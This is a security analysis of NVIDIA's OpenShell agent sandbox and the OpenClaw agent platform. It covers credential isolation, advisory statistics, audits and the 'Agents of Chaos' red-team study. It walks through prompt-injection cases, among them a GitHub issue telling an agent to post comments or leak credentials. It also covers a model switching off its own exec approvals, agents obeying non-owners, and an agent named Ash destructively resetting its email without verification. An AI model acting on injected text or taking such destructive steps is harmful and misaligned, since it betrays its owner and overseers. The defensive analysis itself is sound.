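OpenShell's gateway has a narrower job than OpenClaw's. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) describes it as the only component that users interact with. A user creates an agent, sets its policy, supplies its credentials and exchanges messages with it through the gateway. The agent's code runs elsewhere, so a plugin never runs in the gateway's process.

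The gateway starts a separate supervisor for each agent. The supervisor checks the agent's outgoing requests against the policy, adds credentials and opens the connections.

Inside the sandbox, the agent runs as the child of a broker, a small program without special rights. The broker forwards the agent's network requests to the supervisor and limits which files the agent can open. It relies on two features of the Linux kernel:

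- Seccomp, the system-call filter that containers also use, lets the broker intercept every attempt to open a network connection.
- Landlock restricts a program and its children to a declared set of files and folders.

A compute driver starts the sandbox and the supervisor separately, for example in two containers, and blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor. An agent that got around the broker's filter would still have no other way onto the network. NVIDIA provides drivers for Docker, Podman and small virtual machines.

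### One request to GitHub

Suppose an operator asks an agent to list the open issues in a private GitHub project. The policy lets the agent read from GitHub's API but not write to it.

1. The agent prepares the request with a fake credential, because it has never received the real one.
2. When the agent tries to connect, the broker intercepts the call and forwards it to the supervisor.
3. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the policy.
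4. If the request also passes a separate check on the credential, the supervisor replaces the fake credential with the real one.
5. The supervisor sends the request over its own connection and relays GitHub's answer to the agent.

If one of the issues contains an injected instruction to post a comment and the agent tries to follow it, the supervisor refuses the request at the third step, even if the real credential would allow it. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor can distinguish reading from writing for ordinary web requests, the query language GraphQL and MCP. An instruction to send the credential to an attacker would also fail, because the agent has only the fake one and the attacker's server is not on the list of permitted destinations.

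OpenClaw's optional proxy protects keys from commands in a similar way, but it does not protect them from plugins.

### How the supervisor left the sandbox

OpenShell previously ran a supervisor inside every sandbox. As NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described it in May 2026, the supervisor received credentials from the gateway and started the agent as a restricted child process. The agent had fewer rights than the supervisor, but if it gained root rights in the container, it could presumably have read the supervisor's memory or interfered with its checks.

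By October, the supervisor ran completely separately from the sandbox. The broker handled the jobs that must run next to the agent, while the supervisor kept the real credentials and control over network access decisions. If the agent compromises the broker, it can send made-up requests to the supervisor, but each one must still pass the policy.

The move may have weakened policy rules, allowed in the May design, that depend on which program inside the sandbox is making the connection. A supervisor outside the sandbox probably has to rely on the broker to identify the program, and a compromised broker could name the wrong one.

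File rules also remain partly inside the sandbox. The broker sets them up with Landlock, and the kernel enforces them on the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that these rules do not restrict the broker. They can also be weaker than the operator expects on an old kernel. NVIDIA offers a "best effort" mode, which uses whatever version of Landlock the kernel supports, and a strict mode, which fails if the required version is missing. An operator who depends on the file rules should choose the strict mode.

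### Writing and changing the policy

OpenShell locks the rules for files and processes when it creates a sandbox, so the operator has to recreate the sandbox to change them. Network rules and the choice of model provider can change while the agent works, so the operator can wait to grant access to a service until a task needs it.

Under the May design, the supervisor kept its last working configuration if an update failed, so a brief fault would not interrupt a long task. However, an operator who withdraws access during an attack should confirm that the update has arrived, because the old permission might still apply if it has not.

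Even a supervisor that works perfectly will enforce a policy that permits too much. OpenShell therefore includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within a limit set by the organisation. If they do not, the prover identifies a specific action that exceeds the limit, which a reviewer can use to judge a proposed change.

The prover could catch the kind of gap that OpenClaw's developers left in their list of protected settings. But it can only check permissions that are in its model. If the model omits a side effect of a service's API, the prover could approve a policy that permits that side effect.

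### The same steps in OpenClaw

NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes NemoClaw, a package that runs OpenClaw inside an OpenShell sandbox and stores credentials in OpenShell's gateway. The table compares this arrangement with OpenClaw running alone with default settings.

| Step | OpenClaw on its own | OpenClaw inside OpenShell |
|---|---|---|
| A plugin loads | It runs in the process that holds the gateway's credentials | It runs in the sandbox, away from the credentials that OpenShell stores |
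| The model calls a shell tool | The command runs on the gateway's machine | The command runs in the sandbox, under the limits on files and system calls |
| The command needs a key for an outside service | It may be able to read the real key | It receives a fake key |
| The command connects to a server | It connects directly | The supervisor checks the request and makes the connection |
| An injected instruction changes OpenClaw's settings | The change can remove OpenClaw's protections | The change leaves OpenShell's policy in place |

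Several of the OpenClaw attacks would have achieved less in this setup. A malicious plugin could still read the agent's files and corrupt its work, but it could not copy the keys that OpenShell holds. A model that turned off OpenClaw's exec approvals would still be in the sandbox. The Claw Chain file flaws were in the code that moves files between OpenClaw and a separate tool sandbox, and OpenClaw does not need that code when it runs in the same sandbox as its tools.

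OpenShell does much less to protect people who share one OpenClaw gateway from each other. A caller who escalates from `operator.write` to `operator.admin` still gains control of that gateway and its sessions, and by default the agents can still read each other's conversations. The supervisor checks what leaves the sandbox, so requests between sessions inside it never reach the supervisor. A team that needs protection from its own members would have to give each one a separate sandbox.

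OpenShell protects credentials only if they go through it. If an operator types a key into OpenClaw's settings file inside the sandbox, the agent may be able to read it.

### Separating the worker from the orchestrator

Agent platforms commonly put their tools in a container and leave the rest outside. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) calls the part inside the container the worker and the part outside the orchestrator. The orchestrator runs the agent's main loop and issues tool calls, and the worker carries them out. OpenClaw's built-in sandbox follows this pattern, with the gateway as orchestrator.

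The researchers examined 12 open-source agents for security testing, with the strongest optional protections turned on. With 10 of the 12, someone who controlled the system under test could take over the computer of the person running the agent. These 10 included all three agents that had no sandbox and seven of the nine that ran their workers in containers.

In this sample, separating the worker was necessary but not sufficient. Pasquini and colleagues blame excessive privileges and weak barriers between components. The exact proportion may not carry over to other agents, because the sampled tools deliberately connect to systems that may be hostile. But OpenClaw had a similar weakness when its sandbox accepted a setting that exposed the Docker socket.

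OpenShell can run both the worker and the orchestrator inside the sandbox, leaving only the credentials, network decisions and connections outside. An attacker who takes over a tool may then also reach the agent's main loop and memory, which OpenClaw's built-in sandbox tries to prevent. However, there is less code outside the sandbox to protect, and none of it needs to follow the model's instructions. This design looks better for an operator who mainly worries about credential theft or damage to the host.

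### Misuse of a permitted service

An agent can still do harm with the access it has. If the policy allows it to post comments on GitHub, an injected instruction could make it post a private file there. The supervisor would add the real credential to the request, because the policy permits both the destination and the action. The supervisor would then be a confused deputy, though with far less authority than an OpenClaw gateway.

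Narrow rules reduce this risk but cannot remove it, because the same action can be helpful or harmful depending on what the agent posts. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorised services from the guarantees of their stricter version of OpenShell.

A policy that checked only the address would also have allowed the upload from Claude Cowork to an attacker's account. To stop the upload, the supervisor would have to reject any credential the operator had not supplied.

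A permitted service can also leak a credential by accident, because some services repeat parts of a request in their reply and could return the real credential to the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest credentials that only one client can use, or public-key credentials, where the client signs a request and never sends the secret.

### The components that now need protection

The supervisor is an attractive target because it handles real credentials and processes data from a possibly hostile agent. A bug in how it reads a request could give an attacker the credentials and control of the policy check. Since each agent has its own supervisor, the damage might be limited to that agent's services.

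OpenShell's gateway is an even more valuable target because it manages the policies and credentials of every agent. In June 2026, NVIDIA warned that turning off encryption on the gateway also turned off authentication. NVIDIA's own example for running the gateway in a container turned off encryption and accepted connections only from the same machine. The attacks on OpenClaw's local connections show why that restriction is weak protection. The gateway in this example also needed the Docker socket to create sandboxes, so anyone who took over the gateway could probably have controlled the whole machine.

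NVIDIA has since changed this behaviour. According to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, gateways from version 0.1.6 onward, released on October 27, do not start unless the operator has configured authentication.

### Airlock and the cost of stronger separation

If the driver runs the supervisor and the agent in separate containers, they still share a kernel. An agent that exploited a flaw in the kernel could escape its own container and reach the supervisor's. Airlock, from researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts the supervisor and the agent in separate confidential virtual machines. The processor protects each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host.

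The design assumes that the agent may take over the entire operating system of its virtual machine. That machine therefore has no usable network connection or disk of its own. The supervisor's machine checks every request for a file or a connection, so file rules no longer depend on a kernel that the agent might control. Airlock can also record the agent's actions in an external append-only log, so even an attacker who later takes over the supervisor's machine cannot rewrite entries already in the log.

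Abdollahi and colleagues compared Airlock with unmodified OpenShell by having OpenClaw carry out 12 tasks, six times in each setup, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the model:

| Average per task | OpenShell in one virtual machine | Airlock | Airlock with the outside log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | 95.0 seconds |
| Time apart from models and remote tools | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds | Not reported |

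Local work took a third longer with Airlock, but total time rose by only 7% because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Part of the increase in local work came from the agent taking slightly more steps. Per step, local work took 28% longer. Large transfers slowed more, moving 51 to 70% less data per second between the two virtual machines than between two programs in one machine.

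No commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available, so the researchers used a development board that imitates those features. They expect lower overhead on real hardware. They measured only performance and did not check whether the agent's answers were correct. Their case for Airlock's security rests on an analysis of its design.

These figures measure the overhead that Airlock adds to OpenShell, not OpenShell's own overhead. The closest measurement of that is the transfer rate between the broker and the supervisor. When the two programs ran in separate containers, as they do in OpenShell's default setup, the rate stayed within 13% of the rate without containers. That figure excludes the time the supervisor takes to check a request and replace its credential. NVIDIA reports that the cloud company CoreWeave started sandboxes more than three times as fast on NVIDIA's Vera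 processor as on a leading competitor, but that compares processors and does not measure OpenShell's overhead.

For many organisations, the work of running OpenShell may matter more than a few seconds per task. LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) judged that the cost and management effort of NVIDIA's recommended setup for companies currently look considerable. Somebody has to decide which services each agent may use and what it may do in each one, then revise those rules as the agent's tasks change. An operator tired of refused requests could allow whole services instead of single actions, and the supervisor would then enforce a policy that stops very little.

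## Two reviews of a whole platform, and the dispute over what counts as a flaw

OpenShell can limit the damage from a flaw in OpenClaw, but someone still has to find and fix the flaw. Two outside groups reviewed OpenClaw as a whole in 2026. Suwansathit and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, classified its advisories, and the security company Trail of Bits searched the code for new flaws. Their findings overlap a good deal. OpenClaw's maintainers and their critics disagree about which findings should count as flaws, because that depends on who is supposed to share a gateway.

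### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by component and identified the attack stages at which each component is exposed. They took most of the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, and added one called context manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the model reads so that the model makes the tool calls the attacker wants. For selected flaws, they also compared the code before and after the patch.

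The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 between January 31 and February 16, another 150 followed by the end of February, and 247 more by April 15. The researchers compare the full set with an earlier snapshot of 190:

| Where the flaw was | February snapshot | April 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's connection interface | 40 | 121 |
| Chat channels | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy (allowlists and exec approvals) | 46 | 77 |
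| Tool dispatch, including file and browser tools | 40 | 69 |
| Containers | 17 | 39 |
| Plugin and skill distribution | 7 | 28 |
| Text loaded into the model's context | 5 | 11 |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 |
| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 |
| Communication between agents | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

Command policy had the most advisories in February but only 31 of the 280 that came later, while the gateway and the chat channels together had 165. The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high.

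Many of the study's finer breakdowns still use the February snapshot. For example, the study gives causes for only 35 of the 119 channel advisories in the full set. The other 84 may have different causes.

The counts also depend on where people looked. The security company AISLE, which uses an AI system to search for flaws, says it is the largest source of OpenClaw disclosures, so its choice of targets alone could noticeably change the totals. Channels also offer more places to look, because OpenClaw had adapters for 15 messaging platforms.

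OpenClaw's rules probably affect the counts too. The 470 advisories are presumably those the maintainers accepted and published, since outsiders cannot normally see rejected reports. The maintainers reject reports that treat default access between agents as a vulnerability, which may partly explain why communication between agents has only one advisory.

### Senders identified by names they could change

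The channel flaws matter because a stranger who gets past the list of approved senders can use the agent's tools without attacking the gateway.

In 13 of the 35 channel advisories, OpenClaw checked that list against a name the sender could change. Nextcloud Talk, for instance, gives each user a permanent identifier and a display name. OpenClaw accepted a match on either, so a user who took an approved person's display name was also approved.

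Telegram users have permanent numeric identifiers and optional usernames, and if someone gives up a username, another person can claim it. OpenClaw's tests had confirmed that approval by username worked. The patch kept one of these tests but reversed the expected result, so the same message now had to be rejected. OpenClaw also added a repair tool that replaces usernames in existing configurations with numeric identifiers, because the patch would otherwise have locked out people whom operators had approved by username.

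Another ten advisories concern webhooks that OpenClaw accepted without properly checking their signatures. The remaining 12 cover adapters that leaked credentials or passed injected text to the agent.

The platform could also let a sender chat with the agent but not run privileged commands. GitLab lists a flaw in the Slack adapter that removed this distinction. If the operator let anyone send the agent direct messages, anyone who messaged it could run privileged commands.

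### Checks made separately at each call

Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's main weakness is structural, because each component, and often each function, decides separately whom to trust. They recommend that every request carry a record of its origin and authority, and that OpenClaw check this record wherever one component calls another. They would also label all text that enters the model's context with its source, so that the gateway could consider the source before allowing a tool call.

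The channel flaws are good evidence for this conclusion. The developers of separate adapters made the same mistake, although the messaging platforms document which identifiers are permanent. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 bypasses. That would be a much smaller change than redesigning how requests move through the platform.

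But a central check works only if it receives the right information. In March, the gateway's router did check scopes, but they belonged to the fake administrator that plugin functions had created. A record attached to each request would have helped only if OpenClaw had prevented its own code from replacing it.

### The Trail of Bits audit

Trail of Bits reviewed OpenClaw under Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 51 issues and 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the programme's first week. Trail of Bits says that selected projects get a week of an engineer's time and that the engineer writes patches as well as reports.

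OpenClaw announced the results of its audit by Trail of Bits in September 2026. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the announcement, the audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, 2 high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. Trail of Bits used AI tools to search for flaws, and its staff then reviewed the results. OpenClaw fixed all the issues that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. Trail of Bits does not appear to have published its own report on OpenClaw.

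ClawBeat lists four recurring problems, most of which resemble flaws that other researchers had found earlier in the year:

- Permissions did not carry over correctly when an agent's request took several steps. The invented administrator was an extreme case of this.
- OpenClaw had several internal names for the same thing. A rule that blocks something under one name can miss it under another, much as the February allowlist missed shortened command options.
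- OpenClaw checked one resource or action and then used a different one, as in the Claw Chain file flaws.
- Long-running agent work could continue after someone lost access.

OpenClaw's current rules address the last problem. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode*, removing a person from a session normally stops the work they started there, along with any subagents and commands. Giving someone a lower role stops their work in every session. But if an administrator edits the definition of a role, the change applies only from each person's next message, so it doesn't stop work already under way.

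The audit found no critical flaws, whereas OpenClaw had published 14 critical advisories by the end of April. This suggests the worst early mistakes are gone, though one limited audit cannot establish that. The severity ratings may also reflect OpenClaw's own view of who is trusted. A maintainer of another project in the programme describes an initial conversation about scope, and auditors who accept a project's trust model will use it to rate flaws.

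OpenAI has close ties to both sides of the audit. It runs the programme with Trail of Bits and supports OpenClaw, whose founder leads a team at OpenAI. A published report from Trail of Bits would make the findings easier to assess, though these ties don't show that anyone softened them.

### Why the maintainers closed 746 reports

OpenClaw received 1,309 vulnerability reports between January 10 and the end of April. The project's founder writes in OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that by then the maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 (57%) as invalid. These invalid reports included 95 of the 109 marked critical (87%) and 54% of the other 1,200.

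The founder concludes that reports marked critical are especially likely to be nonsense. The difference is large, but it may arise partly because the maintainers sometimes accept a report and lower its rating, as they did with the flaw that let nodes start agent runs. If GitHub then counts such a report as high, the critical group loses a valid report and its share of invalid ones rises.

Many of the rejected reports sound weak. The founder's examples include reports that plugins can execute code and that someone who already has the gateway's token can misuse it. In another example, from a copy of OpenClaw's security policy in Docs.rs' *moe-reference 1.3.5*, an approved sender uses a built-in command to save a session to a file on the gateway's machine, which OpenClaw regards as an authorised action and not as privilege escalation.

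Other projects have similar trouble. The founder points out that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January after receiving many reports that sounded technical but described nothing exploitable. A maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits says that AI-generated reports usually identify a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model of our project".

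However, a report can be invalid either because the behaviour it describes doesn't exist or because OpenClaw permits it, and the founder's total does not separate the two. For someone whose colleagues can read their private conversations through an agent, it makes little difference that OpenClaw intended this.

### What the critics object to

United Nations University's *From laptop to organization deploying OpenClaw at scale without forking it* argues that OpenClaw was designed for a single user. According to the paper, this design is correct for a personal assistant but a security failure in an organisation, where one user's history, files and keys can become visible to another.

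OpenClaw would agree with much of this, since it recommends separate gateways for people who distrust each other. The two sides disagree about how much responsibility OpenClaw has when such people share a gateway anyway.

CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* assigns responsibility to both developers and operators. It recommends that developers write a threat model before building and make every process an agent starts inherit fixed limits. It also recommends that operators manage an agent much as they would an employee with privileged access, with regular audits and strict rules about what it can reach.

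The maintainers have done a good deal for people who share gateways. The founder writes that most of the hardening deals with threats from multiple users, which most OpenClaw users never face, and that the project did it because companies now run OpenClaw in production. This work is hard to reconcile with a strict view that nothing inside the boundary matters. The maintainers seem to fix many failures of OpenClaw's internal limits as vulnerabilities, but they refuse to promise that those limits will keep hostile users apart.

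### Agents of Chaos

The best-known test of shared OpenClaw agents did not follow several of the project's security recommendations. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI researchers two weeks to interact with six agents and try to make them fail. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run commands on its own virtual machine, and the researchers reached the agents through email and Discord.

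The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and accepted false identities.

In one case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep the password secret from its owner. She later asked Ash to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email and eventually proposed resetting its whole email setup. She approved this twice. Ash then did the reset without properly verifying that the secret was gone, and lost access to its mail.

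Ash was a confused deputy here, because it used its owner's rights to carry out a destructive request from someone else. No login check failed. The owner had put the agent where other people could talk to it, and the model did not reliably limit what they could ask for.

OpenClaw's founder objects that Shapira and colleagues ran the agents with administrator rights, broad shell access, no sandbox and their guardrails turned off, and then presented the results as what ordinary users get. In the original version of their paper, they disclosed most of these choices, writing that the agents had unrestricted shell access, sometimes with administrator rights, and no limits on their tools. But they did not make clear that these settings differed from the defaults, and their abstract referred to "realistic deployment settings".

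They have since added that the setup differed from the defaults and did not follow OpenClaw's recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. They now call the setup a "homebrewed" system for multiple agents and users.

The founder is right about the administrator rights and the untrusted users. The founder's complaint about shell access and sandboxing is weaker, at least for current versions, because by default they use no sandbox and run commands without approval. The agents in the study also ran on isolated virtual machines, which protected the researchers' computers better than an ordinary installation would have.

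Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often. They also describe five cases in which agents resisted, for example by refusing to help forge an email. The study is therefore poor evidence about a private agent with one careful owner, but better evidence about what can happen when an owner shares an agent with people who may be hostile, a setup OpenClaw warns against.

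### Shared sessions in OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026 as version 2026.8.1, made sessions much easier to share. A session's creator or an administrator can let other people read the conversation, suggest changes or take part directly. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that OpenClaw does not present these controls as a security boundary.

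The founder's post describes OpenClaw as built for "one trusted person per agent". The current documentation instead describes several trusted people operating the same agent, with shared histories and a record of who is responsible for each session. It also warns that anyone who can operate an agent can make it do anything it can do.

These controls look a lot like access control. A person can mark a session as read-only, or as a draft, which keeps it out of other people's lists. But administrators can still see drafts, and by default an unsandboxed agent can read other people's sessions. A user who doesn't read the documentation could easily mistake a draft for a private conversation.

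Publishing a session also makes such a mistake more harmful, because anyone with the link can read its current and future messages without signing in. OpenClaw leaves the text of tool results out of the published session, but private information can still appear if the agent repeats it in a reply.

Each person can also save credentials on the gateway for their own account with a model provider. OpenClaw states that this does not protect the credentials from administrators or from code running under the gateway's account. An agent's shell commands run under that account by default, so one teammate could presumably use the agent to read another's credentials.

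OpenClaw 2.0 also has a store for protected secrets but does not encrypt it on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Register. Encryption would help if someone stole the disk, but it would help less against an agent on the same machine if the gateway's account could also read the key.

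This release strengthens the critics' case. A project can reasonably tell users not to share a tool made for one person, but that warning is less convincing once the project invites them to share it. OpenClaw still has a defence, because it limits the feature to people who trust each other and says so plainly. But colleagues often trust each other not to attack the company's computer and still expect some conversations and accounts to stay private.

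### One flaw under different assumptions

The February advisory concerned session tools that reached too many conversations. According to GitLab, the flaw could expose other people's transcripts when several less-trusted users shared an agent.

Version 3.1 of the standard severity scale makes the effect of that assumption visible. For an easy attack over a network that only exposes data and needs no help from a user, the score is

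$$6.42\,C + E$$

rounded up to one decimal place. $C$ is 0.56 for a serious loss of confidentiality and 0.22 for a limited one. $E$ is about 2.84 if the attacker needs an ordinary login and 3.89 if not. If nothing confidential is exposed, $C$ is 0 and the whole score is 0. The following scores are illustrations, not official ratings:

| Who uses the gateway | Loss of confidentiality | Score |
|---|---|---|
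| One person, or a team that shares everything | None | 0 |
| A team that expects a few conversations to stay private | Limited | 4.3 |
| Logged-in clients who must not see each other's work | Serious | 6.5 |
| Clients and strangers who can message an agent without a login | Serious | 7.5 |

The code is the same in every row. OpenClaw now holds that this reach is not a vulnerability in itself, which fits the first row. The maintainers rated the February flaw as medium, which covers scores from 4.0 to 6.9 on this scale and includes the second and third rows.

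Severity can also depend on whether the scorer trusts the model, as with the two flaws that let a model change protected settings. The advisory for the first, as GitLab reproduces it, rates the flaw medium and notes that it did not give remote attackers access without a login. The maintainers rated the second high because they did not trust the model.

The severity scale lets organisations adjust a published score to their own circumstances. An operator who shares a gateway should adjust the score before postponing an update, because a low score may be based on the assumption that everyone on the gateway is allowed to see everything.
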